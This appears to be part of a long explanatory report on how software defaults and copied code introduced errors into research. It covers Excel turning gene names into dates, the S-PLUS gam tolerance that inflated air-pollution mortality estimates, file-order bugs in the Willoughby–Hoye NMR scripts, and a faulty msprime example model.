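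Both percentages are shares of the papers that had a gene list in an Excel file. The affected papers make up about 2 per cent of all the genomics articles in the second scan. Neither scan covered lists that run across a row, lists in plain text files, or papers whose supplementary files were behind a paywall. Both scans also missed any errors in spreadsheets that researchers used but never shared.

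The rate depends partly on how long the gene lists are, so it does not measure how likely a user is to mishandle a vulnerable name, either. A list of twenty genes will seldom include one that looks like a date, while a list of every human gene includes them all. This may be why the rate was highest in prestigious journals, reaching 52.7 per cent in *Cell*. Abeysooriya and colleagues suggest that papers there come with more and longer lists, though they did not test the idea.

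### What harm followed

Date errors in a supplementary file may not have affected the paper's own results. A researcher may run the whole analysis in a programming language and open the gene list in Excel only at the end, to format it for publication. In that case, the errors affect whoever uses the list next.

Gene lists are commonly used for enrichment analysis, which tests whether a list contains more genes from some biological pathway than chance would produce. The program matches each symbol against a database and drops any it can't find, including a cell that contains 2-Sep. The losses are concentrated in certain pathways because genes with similar names often do similar work, and a bad import can remove a whole family. According to *Gene Updater*, the most affected pathways include cell division, the tagging of proteins with ubiquitin, and the production of nitric oxide. The lost genes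 typically lead to missed findings, whereas the fMRI programs produced false ones.

In documented cases, later users have lost genes or inherited bad names, as with the "unknown" genes in Zeeberg's tests. The same group found several converted names in LocusLink, a carefully curated public database of genes, and traced them to a map of matching human and mouse genes that LocusLink had imported. Ziemann and colleagues found errors in 228 of 574 Excel gene lists in the Gene Expression Omnibus, an archive from which researchers take data for new studies. According to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the committee that names human genes learned of the scale of the problem in clinical settings from a project on genetic medicine, but the newsletter gives no example of a patient's result.

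None of these cases shows that a published conclusion was wrong. Neither scan reran any analysis with the names repaired, so the 3,436 papers in the second scan cannot be counted as changed results. In some of them, the names may have been converted only after the analysis, which would leave the results unaffected. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledge the view that such errors matter little for a paper's conclusions, but reply that the errors are a symptom of relying too much on spreadsheets, where other mistakes are just as hard to see. That is a good reason to distrust the working method, but it does not show how many results changed.

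Dates are also a small part of a larger problem with gene symbols. *HGNChelper*, which describes a program for repairing them, reports that only 79 per cent of the symbols in the archive's microarray description files were valid. The invalid share was about 3 per cent in recent files and 30 to 40 per cent in the oldest, which suggests that most of the invalid symbols were out of date. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, published in 2026, gives the example of a microarray from 2016 on which 3,253 of the 22,588 gene names had changed within eight years. An enrichment program would drop those genes too, and they far outnumber the genes whose names look like dates.

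### Warning the users

Pooling the 2021 scan's yearly figures gives an error rate of 31.8 per cent for 2014 and 2015, before the widely reported 2016 paper, and 30.8 per cent for 2017 to 2020. A drop that small could easily be chance, so the publicity had little or no effect.

The work-arounds required too much of users, who had to open Excel first, import the file through a wizard and mark the gene column as text every time. A single co-author who double-clicked the file could undo these precautions. The advice also went out of date. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone and that LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, converted them. By 2021, Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not, so anyone who had switched to Google Sheets because of the earlier finding was no longer safe.

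The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) had also tried to warn users by publicising the relevant Excel settings, before concluding that it "could not possibly reach everybody that uses Excel".

### Renaming the genes

HGNC then consulted researchers who worked on the genes about changing the names. Their first reactions were mixed, and the committee held several more rounds of consultation before renaming the genes during 2019. MARCH1 became MARCHF1, MARC1 became MTARC1, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and DEC1 became DELEC1. The committee published the new guidelines in August 2020. It renamed 27 genes in all, according to Engadget's *Scientists rename genes because Microsoft Excel reads them as dates*.

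A new gene symbol protects even people who have never heard of the problem, which a warning can't do. But it doesn't fix files and chips that still use the old symbol, and it creates extra work for anyone who combines old data with new. *An Endothelial Address for the Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Axis*, a cancer study from October 2026, had to translate the symbols for the MARCH and SEPT gene families in an extra step to match its sources.

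The renaming also covers few species. Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded the gene names of several hundred animals, plants, fungi and protists into Excel, and 1,544 names from 104 species or strains turned into dates. Mouse and rat genes had new names by then, but genes of zebrafish, fruit flies and other species did not. Some human gene names can still turn into dates on computers set to other languages. The researchers found AGO2 converted to August, probably by Excel running in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 converted to January, which is *tammikuu* in Finnish.

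Permanent identifiers avoid most of this problem because they don't look like dates in any language. *Ten common mistakes* recommends using codes such as ENSG00000180096, which stands for SEPTIN1, since they change less often than gene symbols.

### Switching the conversion off

Microsoft first let users disable some conversions in 2022, in a test version of Excel for Windows. The option covered numbers with an E in the middle, such as the RIKEN labels, but Microsoft's *Control data conversions in Excel* listed dates as "planned but not yet available". Microsoft also said it was not changing Excel's defaults. In October 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) announced the option for general use, with dates included.

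The option does not work while Excel is running a macro (a stored sequence of commands), and it protects only unbroken strings. In the example in Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, JAN1 remains text, but JAN-1 may still become a date. In comments under Fifadra's announcement, several users complained that Excel still converted their data with every box unticked. Some may have been describing how Excel displays long numbers, so their comments are weak evidence that the date setting fails.

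A larger limitation is that conversion stays on unless the user turns it off. Most users of SPM and FSL kept the default threshold for their brain scans, and geneticists may likewise leave conversion on, since they have to know about the date problem before they look for a setting that prevents it. Newer versions of Excel show a warning by default before converting data from a text file, according to Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel*. This could help more people than the option alone, because they would see it even if they had never opened the settings menu.

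### The newest counts

The team that ran the 2021 scan then set up an automatic monthly one. In its run of 22 July 2026, *Gene Name Error Monthly Dashboard* (Ziemann, 2026) screened 4,606 genomics articles from that May.

| | 2016 scan | 2021 scan | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Excel gene lists | 3,597 | 11,117 | 410 |
| Papers with errors | 704 | 3,436 | 80 |
| Share | 19.6% | 30.9% | 19.5% |
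| Includes five-digit numbers | no | yes | yes |
| Checked by hand | yes | yes | no |

The rate in May 2026 was about a third lower than in the 2021 scan, which looked for the same kinds of error in the same archive. With 410 papers, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The errors have probably become less common, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the May figure covers only one month, and by then the archive had begun to restrict automated downloads and Ziemann had switched to a different program for fetching the files.

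If the fall is real, the new names and Microsoft's changes could both have contributed, but the total doesn't show how much each did. The converted names are more informative because each stored date includes the year of conversion. One human genetics paper from May 2026 came with two affected tables. The first has 24 converted names, all with dates in 2022. The second has 288, all with dates in March, September or December 2025. So someone processed the second table in a spreadsheet that still converted text to dates, about two years after Microsoft's option became generally available. The table must also have contained either the old symbols or dates from an earlier conversion, since new symbols such as SEPTIN2 don't turn into dates.

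Another flagged file, from a fruit-fly study, contains the codes for 1 September, 5 September and 1 December 2025. The committee's renaming of human genes could not have prevented those errors. A third file contains only the number 92270, which as a date would fall in 2152, so it is probably a false alarm. Ziemann puts the share of false positives at about 1.5 per cent.

Renaming is the most promising of the three remedies for human data, because users don't have to do anything and its effect should grow as old gene lists fall out of use. For species whose genes keep their date-like names, preventing the errors still depends largely on a setting that each user has to find.

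## Air pollution: a default setting that raised mortality estimates

A default setting in S-PLUS, a commercial statistics program, caused errors that were harder to spot than Excel's altered gene names because the wrong numbers looked ordinary. The errors affected studies of air pollution and daily deaths that the US government was using to review its limits on airborne particles. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the setting had raised their own national estimate of pollution's effect on mortality by about half. Research teams then repeated their analyses for about 40 studies at the government's request.

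### Daily deaths and daily particle levels

Research on air pollution began with episodes in which harm to health rose sharply, according to *Time-Series Studies of Particulate Matter* (Bell, Samet and Dominici, 2004). At ordinary pollution levels the effect is much smaller, and researchers look for it with time-series studies. These compare the number of deaths in a city each day over several years with the particle level on the same day or a day or so earlier, to estimate how much deaths rise when particles rise. Smoking habits and incomes hardly change from one day to the next, so they cannot easily explain such a pattern. Weather and season can explain it, because more people die during influenza epidemics and heatwaves, and particle levels also vary with the weather and the time of year.

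The analysis therefore has to remove the effects of weather and season first. Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, give a simplified model for Pittsburgh:

log(expected deaths) = α + β × PM10 + s₁(temperature) + s₂(date) + day of the week

PM10 is the concentration of particles less than 10 micrometres across, and β is the effect the researchers want to estimate. The terms s₁ and s₂ are smooth curves fitted to the data. The analyst chooses only how flexible they are, measured in degrees of freedom. With seven degrees of freedom per year, the date curve can follow the rise in deaths during a winter epidemic but not a one-day spike.

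A model of this kind is called a generalized additive model, and the S-PLUS function gam fits it. It became very popular among air-pollution researchers in the mid-1990s. Dominici and her co-authors found 128 articles from the previous eight years that mentioned such models, in fields from epidemiology to genetics.

### How gam stopped too early

An ordinary linear regression has an exact solution that a computer can calculate directly. With two or more smooth curves, gam has to approach the answer in rounds:

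1. It sets every term to zero.
2. It subtracts the current temperature and date curves from the data and estimates the pollution effect from what remains.
3. It fits the temperature curve, and then the date curve, in the same way, each time subtracting all the other terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the fit of the whole model hardly changes.
5. It adjusts the calculation to suit counts of deaths, which vary more when they are large, and returns to step 2. It stops when this adjustment, too, hardly changes the fit.

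Each of the two loops had a tolerance, which defined "hardly changes", and a maximum number of rounds. In S-PLUS 3.4, both loops had a default tolerance of 0.001 and a default maximum of 10 rounds. Dominici and colleagues recommended a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ and up to 1,000 rounds.

The default tolerance of 0.001 applied to the fit of the whole model, not to the pollution effect, so the function could stop while the estimate that the researchers wanted was still badly wrong. In a hypothetical city with 20 deaths a day, suppose the particle level is typically 20 micrograms per cubic metre above or below its average and the true effect is a 0.4 per cent rise in deaths per 10 micrograms. Pollution then shifts the expected number of deaths by about 0.16 on a typical day, while chance alone moves the count by four or five. An estimated effect that was 50 per cent too high would put the expected number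 off by only 0.08. Correcting that error would improve the usual measure of fit by about 0.03 per cent, which is less than the default tolerance of 0.1 per cent.

The error was larger when the smooth curves could closely reproduce the changes in pollution, a problem statisticians call concurvity. It is then hard to distinguish an effect of pollution from a seasonal pattern, and each round moves the estimate only slightly towards the answer. In Pittsburgh, the correlation between the particle level and the best-fitting curves was 0.60.

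Stopping early can bias an estimate in either direction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards*, but in the US data it pushed estimates up. Stopping early probably has much the same effect as adjusting too little for season, because the function makes its first estimate of the pollution effect before the curves have removed any seasonal deaths. In these data, weaker adjustment for season gave higher estimates. When the Johns Hopkins group cut the date curve from seven degrees of freedom per year to three, the Pittsburgh estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.73 per cent.

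### A test with a known answer

To measure the error, the group ran a known-answer test, which gives a tool an input whose correct output is already known. They fitted the model to Pittsburgh's deaths among people over 75 from 1987 to 1994, treated the fitted model as the truth, and generated 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths from it. They then analysed each series with gam on its default settings, with gam on the strict settings, and with a more conventional regression. The regression built its curves from a fixed set of pieces, so it did not need the cycle in steps 2 to 4.

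| Type of curve and control for season | True effect | gam, default | gam, strict | Conventional regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing splines, tight | 0.51% | 36% too high | 7% | 2% |
| Smoothing splines, loose | 0.73% | 22% too high | 17% | 0% |
| Loess, tight | 0.53% | 42% too high | 18% | 9% |
| Loess, loose | 0.73% | 24% too high | 18% | 1% |

Smoothing splines and loess are two common ways of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. The artificial deaths were generated from gam's own model, which should have favoured gam, but the default settings gave the worst result in every row. In further runs, the percentage error grew as the true effect shrank. The problem was therefore especially serious for air pollution studies, which look for small effects, while a researcher studying a large effect might never have noticed it.

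The strict settings removed only part of the error. With loose control for season, they reduced it from 22 to 17 per cent for splines and from 24 to 18 per cent for loess. Part of the remaining error comes from the method itself, which makes the curves smoother but adds some bias.

### The national estimate

The group then repeated its largest analysis, the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study, which covered the 90 largest US cities. The estimates give the rise in daily deaths for each additional 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre.

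| Method | Rise in deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| gam, default settings (as published) | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| gam, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| Conventional regression, same control for season | 0.21% | 0.06 |
| Conventional regression, looser control for season | 0.31% | 0.05 |

In a city with 100 deaths a day, the published estimate implies about 41 extra deaths over 100 days with particle levels 10 micrograms higher. The strict settings give 27 and the conventional regression 21.

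The first two rows differ only in their settings, so the default accounts for the fall from 0.41 to 0.27. The further fall to 0.21 comes from choosing a different model. Many readers missed this distinction because newspapers reported that the estimate had halved, which is true only of the two changes together. The last two rows show that a reasonable disagreement about how closely the model should follow the seasons changes the estimate by 0.10 percentage points, not much less than the 0.14 points due to the default. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) therefore warned in *New Problems for an Old Design* against treating any one model as correct.

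Every version of the analysis found a link between particles and deaths. Even the lowest estimate is three and a half times its standard error, and Samet and his co-authors put the probability that the effect was above zero at essentially 1, both before and after the correction. But the estimated size of the effect changed, and so did the number of deaths that a regulator could expect a stricter limit to prevent.

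### Standard errors that were too small

Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski found a separate problem in gam, and published it in 2003. The pollution estimate comes with a standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it. Roughly speaking, its square is

noise in the death counts ÷ variation in pollution that the curves cannot reproduce

If the curves can reproduce most of the variation in pollution, little independent evidence remains and the standard error should be large. To save computing time, gam calculated the remaining evidence as if the curves were straight lines. Straight lines reproduce much less of the variation, so gam overestimated the remaining evidence and reported standard errors that were too small. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004) explain in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* that the understatement tended to be worse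 when the curves were more flexible. They trace the shortcut to books on the method published in 1990 and 1992.

In some simulations the square of the standard error was only half its true value. The margin of error is then about 29 per cent too narrow, and a test that should give 5 per cent false positives gives about 17 per cent. Researchers who corrected the tolerance, which had made estimates too large, still got standard errors that were too small because of this shortcut. Dominici and Aidan McDermott, with Trevor Hastie, one of the statisticians who had introduced generalized additive models, wrote an extended version of the function, called gam.exact, that calculates the standard errors properly.

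The shortcut mattered most for studies of a single city. When researchers pool many cities, the uncertainty has two parts, the error within each city and the real differences between cities. If they underestimate the error within cities, they attribute more of the scatter to differences between cities, and the total uncertainty stays about the same. According to Samet and colleagues, this is why the national estimate kept a sound margin of error although the 90 city estimates behind it did not.

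### How the researchers found and announced the error

The Johns Hopkins group found the loose tolerance by testing how much its results depended on the details of the model, rather than by reading code. In the spring of 2002, a different method gave different answers on the same data. Marcello Pagano, a biostatistician at Harvard, wrote in *Computers don't make mistakes, people do* (2002), a message to users of the rival program Stata, that the problem had by then gone unnoticed for five years. He blamed researchers for accepting a default "without investigating its effects".

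That criticism is fair, but it applies to nearly everyone in the field. Dominici and colleagues wrote that using the default settings had been standard practice in environmental epidemiology until they investigated. The function worked as its settings specified, and the same settings may have worked well for problems with larger effects. Calling the case a software "glitch" is therefore a little misleading, because there was no faulty line of code.

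The group released its findings before the journal article appeared on 1 August. It sent the new analysis to scientists and officials by fax and e-mail, and on 4 June it put up a website, as Revkin (2002) reported in *Data Revised on Soot in Air and Deaths*. Scott Zeger, a co-author of the article, advised other S-PLUS users to check for similar problems. According to Revkin, researchers in fields such as pharmacology, genetics and stock-market forecasting also used the program widely. The developers of AFNI, the brain-imaging program, had by contrast fixed their bug without announcing it.

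The maker of S-PLUS changed the defaults in version 6.1 to a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and a maximum of 30 rounds. This protected new users who had never heard of the problem. The new values were still much looser than those the group had recommended, although Samet and his co-authors thought much stricter settings would add little computing time.

After the researchers disclosed the error, the Los Angeles Times predicted in *Air Pollution Deaths Overstated, Study Finds* (2002) that the revision would become ammunition in the long dispute over clean-air limits. The trucking industry's newspaper ran the headline *EPA Admits Findings Faulty*, although the finding came from the university researchers, not the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In January 2003, Colburn and Johnson replied to such readings in *Science* with *Air Pollution Concerns Not Changed by S-PLUS Flaw*, which pointed to the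 many other studies that had found harm.

### The coordinated reanalysis

The discovery came when the EPA was close to finishing its review of the scientific evidence on particles. Time-series studies were a central part of that evidence. Over the summer of 2002, the EPA and its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee identified about 40 studies in the review that the problems with gam might have affected. The EPA asked the researchers to repeat each analysis by other methods and gave them guidance.

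The results went to the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by the EPA and industry. Its president, Daniel Greenbaum, had already written on 20 May that the new estimates were smaller but resembled the old ones in several respects. Special panels of epidemiologists and statisticians reviewed the work, and in May 2003 the institute published it with their commentaries as *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health*. The first part covers the national study, and the second covers the other studies the EPA had selected.

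The new estimates were generally lower, but how much they fell varied widely between studies. The national estimate fell by a third with strict settings and by about half with the conventional regression. Joel Schwartz's group, by contrast, told the EPA that its reanalysed results "did not change substantially". Particles were still associated with illness and death, most clearly from heart and lung disease.

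Nobody could recheck most of the brain-imaging papers, because their authors had not shared the data. In the air pollution case, the original authors still had their data, there were few studies to recheck, and a regulator needed the answers. The authors had to refit their models because they could not reweight saved results, as gravitational-wave astronomers later did. Their work recorded how the results changed as well as how many papers were affected.

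The exercise was limited because the authors checked their own work, and only the review panels provided an outside view. The institute was not asked to judge the original study designs, and the EPA had chosen the studies for their importance to its review. Researchers in other fields who had used gam on its default settings had only Zeger's general advice.

The correction also did not settle how best to adjust for weather and season. In its commentary, the institute said the new analyses had renewed interest in such questions. Paul Switzer, in critical comments on the EPA's assessment, objected that many time-series estimates varied from city to city and were often not significant, or even negative. Some scatter is expected when an effect is small relative to random variation, and researchers pool data from many cities to deal with it. But his objection also applies to correctly computed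 estimates, so changing the tolerance could not answer it.

### The particle standard

The reanalysis added to a delay in the review of the US particle standard. The law required the EPA to complete the review in 2002. Its advisers declined to approve the draft assessment that July, and the agency revised it to include the corrected results. In March 2003, the American Lung Association and other groups sued over the missed deadline, and the final assessment did not appear until October 2004. The corrections do not explain the whole delay, because the advisers also asked for extensive changes to the chapters on toxicology and human health, according to the Congressional Research Service.

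The smaller estimates weakened one argument for strict limits. John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House budget office, told Revkin that the correction would "reduce significantly" some estimates of the benefits of cutting fine particles. He added that it did not cast doubt on the causal link between pollution and premature death.

Much of the case for the standard rested on cohort studies, which follow the same people for years and compare death rates between cleaner and dirtier cities. Time-series studies measure only the effect of short-term changes in pollution. The two best-known cohort studies had tracked more than 550,000 people in 154 US cities and about 8,100 people in six. Neither had used gam, and a reanalysis of both for the Health Effects Institute in 2000 had already largely confirmed their results. Their estimates for long-term exposure were also far larger, so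 the differences between 0.41, 0.27 and 0.21 per cent were small by comparison.

EPA staff concluded in an August 2003 draft that the evidence did not support relaxing the standard. In October 2006, after considering more than 2,000 studies, the agency found that the evidence still linked particles to serious health problems, according to *Air Quality* (Esworthy and McCarthy, 2006). It cut the 24-hour limit for fine particles from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre and kept the annual limit at 15. The decision is only indirect evidence of how much the correction mattered, because these limits apply to particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, while the Johns Hopkins estimate covered particles up to 10 micrometres.

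## Chemistry and population genetics: errors copied with scripts and example code

When the maker of S-PLUS tightened the program's defaults, everyone who installed the new version got the change. Copied code doesn't get corrected this way. If a chemist saves a script from a journal's website, or a geneticist pastes an example from a manual into her own program, the copy stays the same even if the author later corrects the original, and the author usually doesn't know who has copies. A published script for identifying molecules gave different answers on different computers, and nobody reported it for five years. An example in the manual of a genetics simulator modeled human history slightly incorrectly, and researchers published studies that used copies of it.

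### Identifying a molecule from its spectrum

Chemists often work out the structure of a new compound with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. They put a sample in a strong magnetic field and measure the radio frequencies at which its atomic nuclei respond. The frequency for each hydrogen or carbon atom depends slightly on the atoms around it, and chemists express this difference as a chemical shift, in parts per million (ppm). If several structures could fit the sample, they can calculate the shifts each one should produce and choose the structure whose shifts best match the measured ones.

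Most molecules twist into several shapes, called conformers, and switch between them so fast that the spectrometer records an average. Chemists therefore calculate the energy and the shifts of each conformer separately and then average the shifts. Low-energy conformers count for more, because the molecule spends more time in them:

weight of conformer i = exp(−Eᵢ / RT) ÷ the sum of exp(−E / RT) over all conformers

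Here E is a conformer's energy above that of the most stable one, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so a conformer one kilocalorie per mole above the most stable one gets about 18 per cent as much weight.

In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to these calculations in *Nature Protocols*. It included Python scripts that did the averaging, and chemists came to call these scripts the "Willoughby–Hoye" scripts.

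### How the script matched energies with shifts

For each conformer, a quantum-chemistry program writes one output file with the energy and another with the data for the shifts. Willoughby's *nmr-data_compilation.py*, dated August 2013, combines them in four steps.

1. It uses a Python function called glob to get the names of all the output files in the folder.
2. It puts the energy files in one list and the shift files in another, keeping the order in which glob returned them.
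3. It reads the energies and calculates the weights.
4. It assigns the first set of shifts to the first energy, the second set to the second energy, and so on.

Step 4 is correct only if both lists have the conformers in the same order. Alphabetical order would ensure this if the user had named the files consistently, but glob returns the names in whatever order the operating system supplies them. MolSSI's *Processing Multiple Files and Writing Files*, a programming lesson for chemists, prints glob's list of ten files, which begins with ethanol, butanol, octanol and nonanol. The script would have caught every mismatch if it had compared the conformer numbers it read from the file names.

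Suppose a molecule has two conformers, one more stable than the other by a kilocalorie per mole, and one of its carbon atoms has a shift of 174 ppm in the more stable conformer and 170 ppm in the other. The weights are 84 and 16 per cent, so the correct average is 173.4 ppm. If the computer lists the two shift files in the opposite order from the energy files, the script gives the larger weight to the wrong conformer and returns 170.6 ppm.

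A wrong average of this kind always lies between the lowest and highest shifts of the individual conformers, so it looks plausible. A mismatch wasn't visible in the results file either, because the script printed the name of the energy file above each set of shifts, whichever file they had come from. Each completed run ended with a message that the script had "successfully performed the Boltzmann weighting" (weighting by energy).

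### Three answers from four operating systems

Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa had extracted new compounds, the leptazolines, from cyanobacteria while looking for anticancer substances. According to Chemistry World, each compound could have any of eight spatial arrangements that are hard to tell apart by NMR. The group used the scripts to calculate shifts to compare with the measured ones.

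In the summer of 2019 Yuheng Luo, a graduate student supervised by the chemist Rui Sun, tried to verify these calculations before the group published them. His numbers did not match. Sun's students then ran the code on their own computers and found that the answer depended on the operating system, as Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies* recounts. The values for one shift appear in Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*:

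| Operating system | Calculated shift (ppm) |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 (Linux) | 172.4 |

The largest error is 0.8 ppm. That is small compared with 173 ppm, but it can matter when a chemist is choosing between candidate structures whose calculated shifts may differ by very little. Chemistry World pointed out that the error could be larger for other molecules, because the script could mismatch any two conformers.

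The scripts gave different results on two versions of the Mac operating system, Mavericks and Mojave. Willoughby said that they had worked six years earlier because the operating system had handled the sorting. Apple changed the file system between the two versions, which probably explains the difference. A chemist could therefore have got correct shifts from the scripts in 2014 and wrong ones after buying a new computer, without changing the code.

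Luo could find the error because he was not using the group's original computer. A rerun there would normally have listed the files in the same order and reproduced the same number. In a Python forum thread with the same title as the Vice article, one programmer suggested a more general check, a tool that shuffles the order in which the operating system lists files. If shuffling changes a program's answer, the program wrongly depends on file order. This test needs neither a known answer nor a second program. The programmers in the thread also disagreed about who was at fault. One pointed to the warning in Python's documentation that the order is arbitrary, and another replied that the script was older than the warning.

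### What the citation count measures

The University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019) said the error could affect more than 100 published studies that cited the protocol. Vice reported 158 citing studies. Computing wrote "hundreds of studies" in its headline but about 150 in the article.

All of these figures count citations. Rob Keyzers, a chemist in New Zealand, had cited the protocol that year, but told Vice that his group had not run the faulty script. For a published structure to be wrong because of the error, four further things have to be true:

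- The authors ran the script.
- Their computer listed the energy files and the shift files in different orders.
- The mismatched conformers had different weights and different shifts.
- The resulting error was large enough to make the wrong structure fit best.

The second condition is easy to meet on an affected computer. If the order were random, all five conformers would match by chance only 1 time in 120. The last two conditions depend on the molecule. Neither the university nor the news reports gave a figure for any of the four conditions, or named a published structure that had turned out to be wrong. The 158 papers are therefore only candidates for checking. The Hawaiʻi group wrote more strongly in *Organic Letters* that the glitch "calls into question the conclusions of a significant number of papers".

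The methods section often showed whether one of these papers had used the scripts, but authors rarely mention their operating system, because it should make no difference. Luo said that there was therefore "no easy way to know" which results were affected. Even if a paper said "Mac", a reader would still need to know the version.

Some readers could recalculate the average themselves if the authors had published each conformer's energy and shifts, taken from the original output files. A table copied from the script's own results file would not help, because its energies and shifts would already be mismatched. Without the original numbers, readers would need the authors to rerun the analysis, which the authors could do only if they had kept the output files.

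### Repairing the original

Williams and Sun wrote to the protocol's authors in late July 2019. Sun had never reported a bug to a study's authors before and did not know what to expect, but found them "very gracious". They encouraged the Hawaiʻi group to publish, and Willoughby called the result "a beautiful example of science working". The group published its paper in October and urged other researchers to check their results. The paper included revised scripts, which, according to ChemistryViews, sort the files and alert the user to potential problems.

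On 16 October, Harvard's research computing centre told chemists to verify their results again with the corrected version, in *A Cautionary Tale* (Edmon, 2019). The RRID registry, which gives research tools permanent identifiers, includes a warning in its entry for the scripts, *Willoughby–Hoye Python Scripts A-D*. *Nature Protocols* published a one-page *Addendum* (2020) the following July, nine months after the Hawaiʻi paper, and linked to it from the top of the protocol.

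These notices help people who go back to the protocol, look up the registry or follow the news, but not a chemist who has been using a copy of the script saved in 2015. A news article about the script also led a GitHub user to post another copy of the faulty code on 17 October 2019. The new copy still takes its file list from glob without sorting it. It has no version number or warning, so anyone who downloads the file alone cannot tell that a corrected version exists.

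### The out-of-Africa model in the msprime manual

Population geneticists use DNA to estimate how populations grew, split and mixed in the distant past. They cannot observe those events, so they test their methods on simulated genomes whose history they choose. With the simulator msprime, the user writes a short program that sets each population's size, when populations split, and the rates of migration between them.

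Many researchers simulate a model of human population history that Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues published in 2009 in *Inferring the Joint Demographic History of Multiple Populations from Multidimensional SNP Frequency Data*. They fitted it to DNA from 12 Yoruba people in Nigeria, 22 Utah residents of European ancestry and 12 Han Chinese people in Beijing. In the model, an ancestral population in Africa splits, and one branch leaves Africa and later divides into Europeans and East Asians. Anyone simulating the model has to turn its 14 parameters into code. The msprime documentation included a version as an example.

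*A community-maintained standard library of population genetic models* (Adrion, Cole and colleagues, 2020) briefly describes an error in that version. The example should have had only one population in the most ancient period, but it left migration with the European population switched on. Simulated ancestors could therefore move into a European population before it existed.

Msprime starts with the sampled DNA in the present and follows each line of descent backwards until the lines meet in a common ancestor. Two lines can meet only while they are in the same population, and they tend to meet sooner in a small population than in a large one. When the simulation reaches the date of a split, it moves all the lines into the ancestral population, where they should stay. In the faulty example, they could leave again for the leftover population. This delayed meetings between lines that ended up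 in different populations and sped up meetings between lines that ended up together in a small leftover population.

Either effect can win. In an invented example, the leftover population has 2,000 people, and each line has a 0.025 per cent chance per generation of moving in either direction. These are the average times that two lines starting in the ancestral population take to meet:

| Size of ancestral population | Without the error | With the error | Change |
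|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 generations | 13,300 generations | +33% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 generations | 17,100 generations | −14% |

The number of genetic differences between two people grows with this time, so the same missing instruction can make a simulated population too diverse or not diverse enough. The effect on a whole simulation would be smaller than in the table, because many lines of descent meet before they reach the ancient period. Adrion and colleagues call the faulty model "slightly wrong", but no rule of thumb can correct a published number, so somebody has to run the simulation again.

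### Tracing the copies

Updating msprime could not repair the copies, because the instruction was missing from users' own files. Adrion and colleagues write that researchers had published "a number of studies" with copies of the faulty code, but do not name or count the studies. Ragsdale, Nelson and colleagues discussed the example in their 2020 paper on errors in msprime models.

How much harm a copy did would depend on what the study used it for. If researchers compare two methods on the same simulated genomes, the error affects both, and the better method may still perform better. If they compare simulated genomes with real ones to test a theory of human history, the error directly affects the conclusion.

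Readers can seldom tell from a methods section whether a study is affected. *An estimator of first coalescent time reveals selection on young variants* (2019), for example, states that the simulations used msprime and an out-of-Africa model with the estimates of Gutenkunst and colleagues. This description is as full as most, but it would fit a simulation based on the faulty example as well as one based on correct code written independently. There is no evidence that this paper is affected.

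A reader who had a paper's code could check for the error by looking for the instruction that ends migration when the populations merge. This makes the msprime error easier to trace than the NMR one, where the script was public but a reader also needed to know about the computer that ran it. Tracing the msprime error still depends on authors publishing their code as well as naming the simulator.

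### A shared catalogue with a second implementation

Adrion and colleagues introduced stdpopsim, a public catalogue of ready-made population models that began with six species, including humans, dogs and fruit flies. A researcher can load the 2009 history by its label, OutOfAfrica_3G09, instead of writing or copying the model. If the developers find a mistake, they can fix it in the catalogue, and everyone who updates gets the fix. A mistake they miss also reaches everyone, so they check each model before releasing it.

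1. One developer writes the model and documents it. After a review, it enters the catalogue as "preliminary", and the developers keep it out of the online documentation and the command-line program.
2. Another developer writes the same model again from the original publications.
3. An automatic test compares the two versions. If they are equivalent, the developers release the model.
4. If they differ, the two developers look for the cause. If they cannot resolve it, they have to ask the scientists who published the model.

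The version in step 2 is an independent reimplementation, a second program written from the published description rather than from the first program's code. It catches mistakes one developer makes in turning the paper into code, though both developers could still misread the paper in the same way.

Only while making the final revisions to its paper did the team notice that it had never run this check on the 2009 model, OutOfAfrica_3G09. When the developers ran it, they found the migration error, which had come into stdpopsim from the msprime documentation. The paper's co-authors included both Gutenkunst, who had published the model, and Jerome Kelleher, the lead developer of msprime. If they could overlook the mistake, an ordinary user who copied the example can hardly be blamed for it. The episode is good evidence for the value of a second implementation, which revealed the error at once,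 and also shows how easily people can skip a check on a model that everybody already trusts.

Agreement between two versions shows that the code matches the publication, but even a flawless copy reproduces any errors in the published history. *Models of archaic admixture and recent history from two-locus statistics* (2019) refitted the 2009 model to newer statistics and found that it underestimated how strongly certain rare genetic variants occur together, especially in the Yoruba sample.

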